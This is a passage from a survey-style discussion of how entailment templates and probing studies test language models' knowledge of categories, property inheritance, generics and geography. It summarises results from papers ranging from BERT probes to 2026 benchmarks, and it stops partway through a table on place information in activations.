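If a model has learned that cars are vehicles, it should be able to apply this in the plural as well as the singular. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) tested this with BERT. An earlier study had found BERT very good at completing sentences such as "A robin is a ___". Ravichander's team repeated that test, limiting the answers to nine categories (bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable), and then put the same sentences in the plural. BERT completed "A car is a ___" correctly with "vehicle",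 but completed "cars are ___" with "trees".

The original test had only 18 nouns, so a larger one was added with 576 questions based on WordNet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | 18 nouns | 576 nouns |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, singular | 100 | 67.5 |
| BERT, plural | 77.8 | 44.1 |
| BERT, right on both | 77.8 | 36.6 |
| word2vec, right on both | 83.3 | 43.8 |

On the larger set, BERT also got the plural right for only a little over half of the nouns it got right in the singular. Word2vec, which chose the category whose vector was closest to the noun's, was more consistent. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that BERT's success on the original test did not reflect systematic knowledge of categories.

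The plural question may be a poor test of BERT. After "cars are", ordinary text usually continues with a word like "expensive", and all nine permitted answers are unlikely there, so small accidents of training could decide which one ranks highest. The plural failures therefore don't prove that BERT lacked the fact that cars are vehicles. The singular successes are also uncertain evidence, since some may depend on how often phrases like "a robin is a bird" occur in print. Given only the noun followed by a gap, BERT still chose the right category for 30.6% of the 576 nouns, compared with 22.9% for always naming the most common category.

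A third version hid the noun in a sentence from Wikipedia, and the model had to choose the category that could replace it. In a sentence about a surgeon using an awl to make tiny fractures in bone, the hidden noun was "awl" and the right answer was "tool". BERT got 73.7% of these right. It was right in all three versions for only a third of the 186 nouns that had such a sentence.

Different ways of prompting also give different scores. *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (Hanna and Mareček) reports accuracies of up to 57% on hypernyms. An easy remedy for an entailment test is to write each membership template in several forms, such as "x is a robin" and "these are robins", and to count a fact as known only if the model gets all of them right.

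### Having a category fact and using it

BERT's inconsistency could mean that it lacked many category facts, or that it had them but often failed to apply them. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) used two tests to distinguish these possibilities in newer models in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*.

The first test, TAXOMPS, uses direct questions such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" It has 276 pairs of a narrower and a wider category. Each pair also comes with four questions that name a wrong category, such as "Is it true that a cat is a vehicle?", and a model gets credit for the pair only if it answers all five questions correctly. Guessing yes or no at random would earn credit on 1 pair in 32.

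The second test, TaxonomiGQA, requires the model to use the fact. Qin and colleagues built it from GQA, a set of questions about photographs, by replacing each photograph with a written description of the scene and then replacing a noun in the question with a broader category. If the description mentions a dog on a surfboard, the question may be whether the scene contains any mammals. In entailment terms, the description is the premise, "there is a mammal" is the hypothesis, and "dogs are mammals" is the background fact. The test has 148,020 questions about 1,342 scenes, again with four wrong categories for each right one.

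A model might fail on "mammals" because it misread the description. To allow for this, Qin and colleagues calculated a conditional accuracy, which counts the questions about wider categories only where the model was right about the original noun:

conditional accuracy = (items with a wider category answered correctly, given a correct answer on the original item) / (all items with a wider category, given a correct answer on the original item)

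Each item has one question and its four wrong alternatives. A still stricter score gives credit only if a model is right about the dog and every wider category in the chain, such as canine, mammal, vertebrate and animal.

Qin and colleagues tested seven pairs of models, each consisting of a text-only model and a version of it trained further on images. On TAXOMPS, both versions did well and scored about the same in most pairs. On TaxonomiGQA, the image-trained version did better in six of the seven pairs, although the test contained no images. The two versions also arranged categories internally in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. Image training apparently made the models better at applying facts without changing the facts they knew.

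The versions with image training may have had an advantage from seeing the original GQA questions. However, without the scene descriptions, their accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 89–99% to 49–60%, so they hadn't simply memorised the answers. A stronger objection is that the wrong categories in TAXOMPS are often far from the right one. A model can reject "vehicle", "fruit", "tool" and "vegetable" for a cat with only a rough idea of what cats are, so models with equal scores on such questions could still differ in finer knowledge. The models were also small, at 7 to 11 billion parameters.

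Still, the comparison helps interpret results from entailment templates. If a text-only model answers that dogs are mammals but can't find the mammal in a description of a dog, its mistake isn't due to a missing fact. Testers can check whether missing facts explain mistakes elsewhere in a suite by asking the model directly for each background fact.

Even very small models now know most everyday categories when asked directly. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, put 16,903 questions of the form "Is it true that a Y is a type of X?" to two Qwen3 models. The right answer was "no" for 14,863 of them, so plain accuracy would reward a model that always said "no". They used the F1 score instead, which for each answer combines precision *p* (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) with recall *r* (how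 many of the questions with that answer it finds):

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

This score, averaged over "yes" and "no", was 78.5% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 88.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Always answering "no" scores 46.7%.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the models could use these facts on photographs. They used a small network to connect each language model to another network that had been trained only on images. They trained only the small network, leaving the other two unchanged, on questions about narrow categories such as "Is there a sparrow in this image?" In the strictest version, the training included no questions about wider categories. The combined system could still tell, with above-chance accuracy, that a new photograph of a sparrow showed a bird. The link from sparrow to bird must have come from the language model, since no other part of the system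 had been trained on the word "bird".

This worked only if the pictures in a category resembled each other. When Xu and colleagues retrained the connection with bird names attached to random pictures, such as "parrot" for a bandage, performance fell to chance. It stayed above chance when they swapped the bird names among pictures of birds. The models had the fact that parrots are birds in both cases, but applied it only when the pictures labelled with bird names looked alike.

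### Whether a model knows which category is wider

OntoLAMA leaves out reversed pairs, but *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) focuses its test on the direction of relations.

"Robin" and "bird" often appear together in print, so a model may connect them without knowing how they are related. Cao and colleagues therefore also tested models with dictionary definitions in place of the words. They showed a model two definitions and asked how the second sense was related to the first: wider category, narrower category, opposite, whole or part. They then asked again with the definitions in the other order. To get any credit for a robin and a bird, a model had to answer "wider" when the bird came second and "narrower" when the robin did.

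The test has 3,069 pairs of senses, in every combination of five languages. Of these, 2,332 pair a category with a wider one. Seventeen models answered with a single digit and no written reasoning. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1, on the category pairs for the models that did best without examples. The last two rows are for comparison. The trained classifier is a small network that Cao and colleagues fitted to other definition pairs from the same data.

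| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Trained classifier | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Random guessing | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The other twelve models scored between 0 and 0.50 without examples. On average, models were right in both orders for 22% of the category pairs and in only one order for 39%. In about two thirds of the cases with one right answer, they gave the same answer both times, as if a robin could be a kind of bird and a bird a kind of robin. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models capture too little about the direction of the relation.

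The averages make current models look worse than they are, partly because some small models hardly followed the instructions and every invalid reply counted as wrong. Gemma 4 12B gave a valid digit only 19% of the time without examples, and Marco-Nano almost never did. Models also had to answer with a single digit, without first writing out what each definition describes and how the two are related. Written reasoning would probably help, as it does with recall. Cao and colleagues have no human scores for comparison, and some definitions may be too vague for anyone to be sure of the answer.

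GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 0.72 to 0.51 when its prompt included five solved examples. The examples can't have removed any knowledge of categories, so a score on this test, as on the others, partly depends on how the model interprets the task. Unfamiliar terms such as "hypernym" don't seem to be the problem, because replacing them with plain descriptions made almost no difference to the score of the one model Cao and colleagues tried this on.

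The repeated answers are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that membership templates should give every entailed pair a reversed partner labelled neutral, as in the hand-written FANCY set. This is easy to add, and a model that treats "robin" and "bird" as merely related would then get one of the two wrong.

### Supplying the category facts

If missing category facts cause a model's mistakes, supplying those facts should correct the mistakes. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez looked up the words in each premise and hypothesis in ConceptNet and added the relations they found to the prompt. One of their premises is that a dog is jumping with a ball in its mouth. ConceptNet's links show that a dog is an animal, which supports the hypothesis "An animal with a ball". ConceptNet also lists a dog as distinct from a cat, which counts against "A cat with a ball".

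Adding the relations alone barely helped. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez then sorted them into four groups by how a term in the hypothesis relates to the premise: wider or equivalent, contrasting, narrower, or unrelated. In the full method, the model answers once for each group, and a decision tree (a set of rules learned from labelled examples) combines the four answers into one. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,104 pairs from a diagnostic set with two labels.

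| Added to the prompt | Llama 3.2 | Phi-3 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60.0 | 76.8 |
| relations taken directly from ConceptNet | 59.8 | 77.3 |
| all four groups together | 61.5 | 77.4 |
| each group separately, with a decision tree | 63.5 | 77.9 |

The direct relations changed the total by about two pairs for Llama and five for Phi-3. The full method had a larger effect on other datasets, such as SNLI, where it raised Llama 3.1 from 63.1% to 74.7%. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez conclude that the models need structured knowledge because raw facts alone don't fill the gaps.

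The decision tree could also explain the improvement. It learns from correct labels, so it can offset a model's biases, such as answering "entailment" too often, even if the ConceptNet relations contribute nothing. A fair comparison would give the tree four answers from prompts without any relations, but the published ablation doesn't include this test. A simple majority vote over the answers did about as well as the unaided model or worse, so much of the improvement depends on the tree.

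Some of the relations are also wrong. In a worked example about a man in a long-sleeved white shirt, the list of wider terms includes "is a" T-shirt for the shirt, which is backwards. The diagnostic set also covers a broad range of linguistic skills, so missing category facts can explain only some of the mistakes on it. Adding the facts only to membership templates, where every label depends on a category fact, would be a much more direct test.

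## Testing whether a model applies a category's properties to its members

The other pattern in Tarunesh and colleagues' taxonomic templates starts from the category. The premise is "B has property P", the hypothesis is "A has property P", and the background fact is that every A is a B:

- Premise: Mammals have belly buttons.
- Background fact: Whales are mammals.
- Hypothesis: Whales have belly buttons.

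If every A is a B and every B has a property, then every A has it, so the label is entailment. If no B has the property, the claim that A's have it is labeled a contradiction. For example, if fish don't have belly buttons, "Salmon have belly buttons" must be false, because salmon are fish.

The inference doesn't work in reverse, from a member to its category. Suppose whales have the invented enzyme dorvase. Other mammals may have it too, or whales may be the only ones, so "Mammals have dorvase" is neutral. If A is the set of whales, B the set of mammals and P the set of animals with dorvase, then A ⊆ B and B ⊆ P imply A ⊆ P, but A ⊆ B and A ⊆ P don't imply B ⊆ P.

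People do generalise from one kind of animal to others, though. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) cite a 1990 psychological finding that people who learn that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales. Annotators who apply the "most likely true" standard may therefore accept an inference from robins to birds, so the neutral label of a reversed pair needs checking.

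### Leap-of-Thought

Tarunesh and colleagues modelled their pattern on *Leap-Of-Thought*, in which Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa to mark hypotheses like the one about whales as true or false. Their program took a category fact ("a whale is a mammal") and a property of the category ("a mammal has a belly button") from ConceptNet and WordNet, which together give a true hypothesis. It then added four distractors:

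1. the same property with another category ("a fish does not have a belly button")
2. a statement about the subject and that category ("a whale is not a fish")
3. some other statement about the subject
4. some other statement with the same predicate as the hypothesis

For a false hypothesis, the program started from the statement about fish, looked up a kind of fish, and produced "a salmon has a belly button". The text mentions one category with the property and one without it, so the model has to connect the subject with the right category. Half of the hypotheses are true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. When Talmor and colleagues replaced the subject with nonsense words such as "foo", accuracy was 55.6%, so the model could work out only a few answers from the rest of the text.

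RoBERTa was trained on 30,906 examples. The 1,289 test examples had different subjects and categories, so the model could not have learned the test facts during this training. Half of the training examples left out the category statements. Without such examples, the model answered "false" whenever a category fact was missing, much as a strict reader would, so its answers did not show whether it had learned the fact.

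The researchers then tested the model with the hypothesis alone, with the category fact stated, and with the category fact removed but the property statements kept. The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and relation | Hypothesis alone | Linking fact stated | Linking fact left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, categories | 65.2 | 99.7 | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa, parts and wholes | 70.8 | 99.4 | 86.9 |
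| RoBERTa trained on other tasks, categories | 65.4 | 98.4 | 79.1 |
| ESIM, categories | 61.3 | 79.8 | 76.1 |

The second row tests a relation that the training examples did not include. For example, if a hand has cells and a cell has atoms, then a hand has atoms. RoBERTa did about as well on this relation as on categories. The model in the third row had learned to answer general yes-no questions and to reason from stated rules, but its training never required it to do both at once. ESIM is an older kind of network that starts from fixed word vectors.

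Comparing the conditions helps to explain a wrong answer. If the model answers incorrectly even when the text states the category fact, it has failed to infer, because the text contains everything it needs. If it answers correctly only when the text states the fact, it probably lacks the fact or failed to recall it. An item that the model gets right from the hypothesis alone is poor evidence about inheritance.

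RoBERTa was wrong on 0.3% of the items when the category fact was stated and on 11.2% when it wasn't, so almost all the errors in the second case were due to missing category facts. RoBERTa may well lack the fact for more than 11% of the items, because guessing gives the right answer half the time.

Talmor and colleagues checked this explanation by testing the model directly on the omitted category facts, such as whether a whale is a mammal and whether it is a fish. The model got 99.7% of the inheritance items right when it answered both questions correctly, 70.0% when it answered only one correctly, and 13.0% when it answered neither correctly. The last figure is far below chance, but a model that classifies a whale as a fish should also predict that it has no belly button, and RoBERTa mostly did so. Stating the correct facts wherever the model's direct answers had been wrong raised overall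 accuracy from 88.8% to 98.3%.

Pretraining might also have influenced the model's answers about whales' belly buttons. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test with meaningless properties such as "is a group-1" and found the same pattern: 95.0%, 66.3% and 7.1%.

This is the clearest evidence in the early work that a model's inferences depend on category facts it has stored. But ESIM scored 76.1%, so loose associations between words may be enough for many of the items. RoBERTa also had only two labels, so it never had to label a reversed pair as neutral.

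### Exceptions

"Mammals have belly buttons" also has doubtful cases, such as platypuses, which hatch from eggs. Linguists call such sentences generics. They make a general statement about a kind without a word like "all" or "most", and they can be true despite exceptions. "Birds fly" is the usual example. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that generics don't simply mean "most". "Ducks lay eggs" is true although male ducks don't, and "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most of them are.

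Exceptions can make a template's label wrong. Suppose the premise is "Birds fly" and the list of 20 birds includes three that can't fly (the penguin, the ostrich and the kiwi). The program will label "Penguins fly" as entailment. A model that knows which birds can fly will reject three of the hypotheses and score 85%, while a model that knows only that all 20 are birds will score 100%.

The writer can avoid this by using only properties that every member has, such as feathers for birds. The premise is then true and sounds natural. However, someone has to check each member, and the model may already have learned the conclusion, for example that robins have feathers.

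Another remedy is to write "All birds fly". "Penguins fly" now strictly follows, but from a false premise, so the model has to disregard the fact that penguins don't fly. A model that answers "contradiction" may still have the information that penguins are birds, but be responding to the falsehood of the hypothesis. "All birds have dorvase" avoids both false premises and known exceptions, though hardly anyone would write such a sentence.

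Adding "all" makes the label correct, but it may not change how a model interprets the premise. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on inferences such as the one from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" to "Chuck is cute". When asked whether one could reasonably infer the conclusion, the models correctly answered "yes" 80.5% of the time. When asked whether it followed deductively, they correctly answered "no" only 25.1% of the time. With "All cats are cute" as the premise, the conclusion does follow deductively, and they correctly answered "yes" 74.8% of the time. They therefore answered "yes" to the deductive question about 75% of the time with or without "all". They may have interpreted "cats" as "all cats", or they may just have favoured "yes".

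The best of these models could handle exceptions that the text stated. Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% over 15 patterns of reasoning, one of which concludes that Tweety doesn't fly because Tweety is a penguin and penguins, unlike other birds, don't fly. Among the models that had scored above 75% without step-by-step reasoning, asking for it lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, partly because they began to treat exceptions as disproving the generic. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) found that seven models responded to exceptions much as people do, but that most of them did not consistently keep agreeing with a generic after reading an irrelevant example ("Lions have manes") or even a supporting one ("Owls fly").

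Newer models can still make mistakes when a later fact introduces an exception. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses hierarchies of invented categories and reveals facts about them one at a time. Members inherit a category's properties unless a later fact blocks this, and after each fact the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to a question about one member. With a single chain of categories, GPT-5.1 answered 93.0% of questions correctly on the easier hierarchies and 70.5% on the harder ones. With branching hierarchies, it scored 96.6% and 80.3%.

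GPT-5.1 was 25 points less accurate when a new fact overturned its earlier "yes" than when the fact supported that answer. For Qwen3 32B, the gap was 30 points without written reasoning and 7 points with it. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, had almost no gap. All the categories were invented and the text supplied every fact, so these errors were failures of inference.

### Invented members and distracting text

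*COMPS* states the category fact in the text and leaves the model to supply the property, the reverse of *Leap-Of-Thought*. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) used premises such as "A wug is a robin", with the hypothesis that a wug can fly, which follows from the background fact that robins can fly. Because the wug is invented, the model can't have memorized the hypothesis.

*COMPS* uses probabilities instead of entailment labels. It compares the probability that a model gives to "can fly" after a text about a robin and after a matching text about a penguin, and counts the model as right if the first is higher. In the harder versions, the text mentions both animals, and the comparison is between the wug and a second invented creature, the dax. The table gives the average accuracy of 22 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on about 13,800 pairs per version, where chance is 50%.

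| Version | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known animals | "A robin can fly" against "A penguin can fly" | 67.1 |
| Invented member | "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" against the same with "penguin" | 68.9 |
| Distractor first | "A dax is a penguin" comes before the sentence about the wug | 59.2 |
| Distractor in between | "A dax is a penguin" comes after the sentence about the wug | 47.2 |

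The models got 41.3% of the invented-member items right where they had failed on the known animals. They could hardly have relied on inheritance for a property that they did not attribute to robins, so the second row is weaker evidence of inheritance than it appears.

Adding distractors lowered accuracy more. GPT-type models tended to assign the property to whichever creature the text had mentioned last, and the larger ones did so more often. GPT-J, the largest of the 22 models with 6 billion parameters, scored 26.2 points below chance with the distractor in between. That figure covers only items where it had attributed the property to the right known animal, so it mostly had the fact but applied it to the wrong creature. GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters also scored below chance on a smaller sample.

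Two years later, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, showed that part of the problem was the lack of guidance about the task. They gave 12 models up to six solved examples, and most models improved from chance to about the level of their knowledge of real animals. However, the examples always had the right creature in the same position, so a model could have learned to copy the position. Test items with the right creature in the other position showed that the models were mostly not doing this.

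Several models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, did choose by position when they changed the task to a question, such as which of the two creatures has a flat tail. These models did badly when the position pointed to the wrong creature. Models further trained to follow instructions were more reliable, although one of them, OLMo 7B Instruct, preferred the first creature even after examples that favoured the second. An inheritance template with two subjects should therefore put the correct subject first in half of its instances.

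### Category membership or similarity

A model could accept "Robins have dorvase" because robins are birds, or because robins are similar to birds in general. People seem to rely partly on similarity. In a 1998 study, Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds.

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with questions like "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" They paired 44 broad categories with 2,016 members and as many non-members. Half of the non-members were as similar to the category as possible, and half were as dissimilar as possible. One of their similarity measures is based on which of three things people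 picked as the odd one out. On this measure, a bee (0.92) is more similar to the category "bird" than a penguin is (0.82).

The models accepted members and rejected non-members 79% to 90% of the time. Their preference for "yes" also rose with an item's similarity to the category, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 for the odd-one-out measure and 0.26 to 0.42 for a measure based on word use. These correlations partly reflect the choice of pairs, since members are mostly more similar to their category than non-members chosen to be dissimilar. Comparisons among members and among non-members are better evidence, and they indicate that the answer depended mostly on membership but also on similarity. On average, the models favoured "yes" for both similar and dissimilar members, but more strongly for the similar ones. They usually favoured "no" for similar non-members, although Llama 3 8B favoured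 "yes" for those rated similar by the odd-one-out measure.

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the activations responsible. They ran a model on a question about a member and another about a non-member, and copied part of the activations from the first run into the second. If that part carries the information that one thing is a kind of the other, the second answer should change from "no" to "yes". They used a training procedure to find the part that worked best. Copying was most effective in the middle layers, around the last piece of the word for the possible member ("corgis" in the example).

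With the odd-one-out measure, the copied activations produced the expected answer for 80% to 85% of a balanced set of questions. For questions where membership and similarity pointed in opposite directions, such as ones about penguins and bees, the figure fell to 63% to 67%. With the measure based on word use, the figure fell by only 3 to 5 points. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' activations entangle information about membership and similarity. But the models themselves may answer the conflicting questions less reliably, so some of the drop could come from correctly copying a wrong judgement.

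An experiment by Sobotka and colleagues suggests how such entanglement could arise. They invented eight creatures in a three-level hierarchy and mixed sentences about them into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The sentences never named a category, but creatures in the same group shared properties, and closer relatives shared more of them. One creature also had an extra property that the text never mentioned for its closest relative.

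For the close relative, the models gave this extra property a higher probability than properties they had learned for more distant creatures. The difference disappeared when the creatures shared no properties. In OLMo 2 1B, grouping the creatures by the similarity of their activations reproduced the whole hierarchy. Larger models trained on the same amount of text showed a weaker effect, perhaps because they memorised individual facts faster and relied less on the groups.

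This is an inference from one member to another, which isn't strictly valid, and a world of eight creatures is very simple. Still, the models formed their categories only from shared properties, so belonging to a category is almost the same as being similar to its members. If models learn about birds in a similar way, they should be less likely to apply a new bird property to a penguin, which lacks several typical ones, than to a robin.

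An inheritance template can test whether a model relies on category membership or on similarity if its word lists include unusual members and non-members that resemble members. With the premise "All birds have dorvase", the program could test robins, penguins and bees. If the model accepts robins and rejects penguins, but classifies penguins as birds when asked directly, it is probably relying on similarity.

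## Testing geographic and other world facts

The city-country template works much like property inheritance, but with a place inside a larger place instead of a category inside a wider one. Let L be the area of Lahore and K the area of Pakistan. The background fact is L ⊆ K. If "Patrick lives in Lahore" is true, his home is in L and therefore in K, so he lives in Pakistan.

### Which statements carry over from a city to its country

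This argument works for any statement that only requires something to be or happen somewhere inside the place, so "was born in", "works in" and "visited" behave like "lives in". For example, *Teach the Rules, Provide the Facts* (Rozen, Amar and colleagues, 2021) treats "John visited Chicago" as entailing "John visited Illinois".

Negation reverses the direction of entailment. Someone who has never visited Kenya has never visited Mombasa, but someone who has never visited Mombasa may have visited another part of Kenya, such as Nairobi. Superlatives also reverse it, because a larger area contains more cities to compare. São Paulo is the largest city in South America, so it must be the largest in Brazil. Auckland is the largest city in New Zealand but not in Oceania, where Sydney is larger. "Is the mayor of" supports no inference in either direction, because it links a person to a city's government,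 not to an area.

| Statement | From the smaller place to the larger | From the larger place to the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| lives in, was born in, visited | entailment | neutral |
| has never lived in, has never visited | neutral | entailment |
| is the largest city in | neutral | entailment, if the city is in the smaller place |
| is the mayor of | not entailed | not entailed |

A model could label every entailed "lives in" item correctly by treating any replacement of a city with its country as entailed. It would then wrongly label "is the mayor of Pakistan" as entailed by "is the mayor of Lahore", so a tester could detect the shortcut by using both predicates with the same list of cities. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez recommend a method close to this shortcut. It treats both "is part of" and "is a" as links to a more general term, and counts such a link from premise to hypothesis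 as support for entailment. This supports the right label for "lives in" but the wrong one for "is the mayor of".

When the premise names a country and the hypothesis names a city in it, the label is neutral because the person could live elsewhere in the country. Under the "most likely true" standard, however, the label depends on how the population is spread. Nearly two thirds of Iceland's people live in Reykjavik and its suburbs, so a reader could reasonably conclude that someone who lives in Iceland probably lives in the Reykjavik area. A test builder should therefore leave out countries dominated by one city, as well as city-states.

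Templates can also chain a city to its country and the country to its continent, but each smaller place has to lie entirely within the larger one. For example, Cayenne is in France, because French Guiana is part of France. Most of France is in Europe, but Cayenne is in South America.

### What a contradiction needs

"Patrick lives in Lahore" rules out "Patrick lives in Norway" only if Pakistan and Norway don't overlap, both sentences are about the same Patrick at the same time, and he has only one home. "Was born in" makes the last assumption unnecessary, because a person is born in only one place. However, people born in Lahore before 1947 were born in British India. "Visited" doesn't work, because Patrick may have visited both countries.

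Some datasets assume that the premise and hypothesis describe the same event, which changes how some pairs are labeled. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, explain that the crowd workers for SNLI made this assumption. Under it, "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi". The pair would be neutral in the older entailment datasets, which don't assume a single event.

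Rozen and colleagues' data include similar pairs labeled neutral. In one, the premise is that the company Emporis will post some forms on its website, and the background fact is that Emporis is German. They replaced Germany with France in the hypothesis, which became "A company in France will make the forms available on its website". The label changed to neutral because a French company might post the forms too. A classifier that has learned to treat both sentences as describing the same event could answer "contradiction" here even if it has the information that Emporis is German.

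Disputed places such as Sevastopol break the assumption that two countries don't overlap. A program looking for a wrong country to put in the hypothesis could pick the other claimant.

### Nobel laureates, brakes and social media

Besides cities and countries, the world templates that Tarunesh and colleagues wrote in 2021 cover Nobel laureates, braking and social media, each of which requires a different kind of background knowledge.

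Each laureate's contribution, like each city's country, is a separate fact in a table. A model can't infer what Alexander Fleming discovered from what Marie Curie discovered, so a hundred instances can test up to a hundred facts. But because laureates are real people, a model may be able to judge the hypothesis from memory without using the premise.

A template can test a causal regularity, such as that braking slows a car. The premise might be that Helen is driving and presses the brake, and the hypothesis that her car slows down. Replacing Helen with 99 other drivers doesn't test anything new about the world, because every instance depends on the same regularity. The label also holds only in ordinary conditions, since a car on a steep, icy hill may not slow down when the driver brakes.

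A template might assume that the person with more social media followers is more popular. This is a social expectation that readers will mostly accept, although no reference work lists it and people can buy followers. The later LoNLI suite has another example, which Tarunesh and colleagues describe as a test of common sense and numerical comparison. Grace asks Albert for 20 dollars and he refuses. The hypothesis is that she has a better chance of getting 40 dollars from him, and the label is contradiction. The annotators all agreed with that label, but a model that gets it wrong may have misjudged either the numbers or how people behave.

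### What an average over five templates can show

Across the five world templates, BERT scored 37%, DistilBERT 30% and RoBERTa 68%. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so BERT and DistilBERT were close to chance.

The averages don't show how any of the models did on cities. The five templates count equally because each has 100 instances. RoBERTa's average of about 68% could therefore come from 0% on the city template and 85% on each of the others, or from 100% on the city template and 60% on each of the others. BERT's average of about 37% is also compatible with any city score from 0% to 100%. The 2021 paper gives separate results for 29 templates, but none of them is a world template.

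RoBERTa's lead over BERT totals 155 points, so it must come from at least two templates. It is therefore more reliable than BERT's lead over DistilBERT, which a 35-point difference on a single template could explain. But Tarunesh and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large with BERT-base, which has about a third as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't show which feature of RoBERTa made the difference.

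Even with separate scores, the average would be a poor measure of "world knowledge" in general. The five templates weren't sampled from a wider list of world facts, and they don't cover law, medicine or most of history. If the suite had included five templates about cities and none about brakes, the same models might have had quite different averages.

### Exchanging one country for another

Glockner and colleagues had already tested countries and nationalities in a different way. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word in a premise from SNLI, so that a sentence about Mexico became one about Peru. They paired countries and nationalities that are close geographically, like Japan and China, or culturally, like Argentina and Spain. All the replacement words occurred in the SNLI training data, so a model could not fail because a word was new to it.

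Replacing words automatically can produce nonsense, such as "Michael Syria" in place of "Michael Jordan". The researchers therefore discarded hypotheses in which the new word formed a rare two-word combination. Three crowd workers then checked every remaining pair. This left 8,193 pairs in 14 groups. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1%.

The table gives accuracy in percent for two geographic groups and two others. The first three models learned only from SNLI and word vectors. KIM extends ESIM by adding WordNet's relations between words as input. The WordNet rule, which involves no learning, predicts contradiction if two words are opposites or share a close ancestor in WordNet's hierarchy.

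| Model | Countries (613 pairs) | Nationalities (755) | Colours (699) | Planets (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 15.2 | 37.5 | 85.0 | 31.7 |
| ESIM | 25.4 | 35.9 | 96.1 | 3.3 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 66.2 | 70.9 | 87.0 | 21.7 |
| KIM | 70.8 | 73.5 | 98.3 | 5.0 |
| WordNet rule | 100.0 | 78.5 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

ESIM could handle this kind of contradiction, since it got 96.1% of the colours right. Glockner and colleagues suggest that countries were harder because their word vectors are so similar. Across the contradiction pairs, accuracy fell from 46.2% for the least similar words to 20.2% for the most similar. How often the two words had appeared as a contradiction in training mattered even more. ESIM was right on 40.2% of pairs whose words had never appeared that way, and on 98.5% of those whose words had done so at least 100 times. It had apparently learned mostly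 pair by pair which words exclude each other.

These items need very little geography, since a model only has to recognise that Mexico and Peru are different countries, not where either of them is. They test one of the assumptions behind a contradiction in the city-country template rather than the containment fact itself. Nearly all the labels are also "contradiction", so a program that always gave that answer would score 87.4% on the whole set, more than KIM (83.5%) or the WordNet rule (85.8%), and close to 100% on countries. A high score would therefore mean little, but the low scores show that the models mistook similar words for equivalent ones.

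KIM's results suggest that having the relation isn't always enough. KIM did much better than ESIM on countries but scored only 5% on planets, where the simple rule scored 100% using the same source.

Rozen and colleagues tried to teach the rule separately from the facts. They estimated that less than 0.05% of MNLI involves this sort of location inference, so training on MNLI gives a classifier very few examples of it. They used facts from Wikidata to collect 1,004 items about US places and the states that contain them, and 1,200 about companies and their countries. Places and companies in the test items did not appear in the training items. Tarunesh and colleagues did not have this separation when they trained RoBERTa on parts of the template suite.

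Their model, InferBert, looks up how the two terms in a pair are related and adds a marker for that relation to BERT's activations. For example, it marks Texas as the location of Baytown without needing stored information about Baytown. On the location and company sets and two others, it scored up to 17.5 points above the next best model with added knowledge. A few hundred examples can therefore teach much of a rule if the facts come from elsewhere. The same items could also test a model that is given no facts, since it would need to have learned about the test places in pretraining.

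### Coordinates, population and borders in activations

A model may have information about places that it doesn't use when it assigns labels. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) looked for such information in models' activations. They put the names of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories into short sentences such as "He lives in X", recorded the activations for each name, and trained small networks on them to predict coordinates, population, and whether two countries share a border.

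A small network might find patterns in any set of numbers, so they repeated the training with the correct answers shuffled. For coordinates and population, they report the probe error reduction:

PER = 1 − (error with the real answers) / (error with shuffled answers)

If a network misses by 4,000 km on average and the shuffled version misses by 8,000 km, the network has a PER of 0.5. For borders, the shuffled version was right about half the time. The two PER columns in the table use different kinds of error, so they aren't comparable.

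| Model | City coordinates (PER) | City population (PER) | Borders (% correct) |
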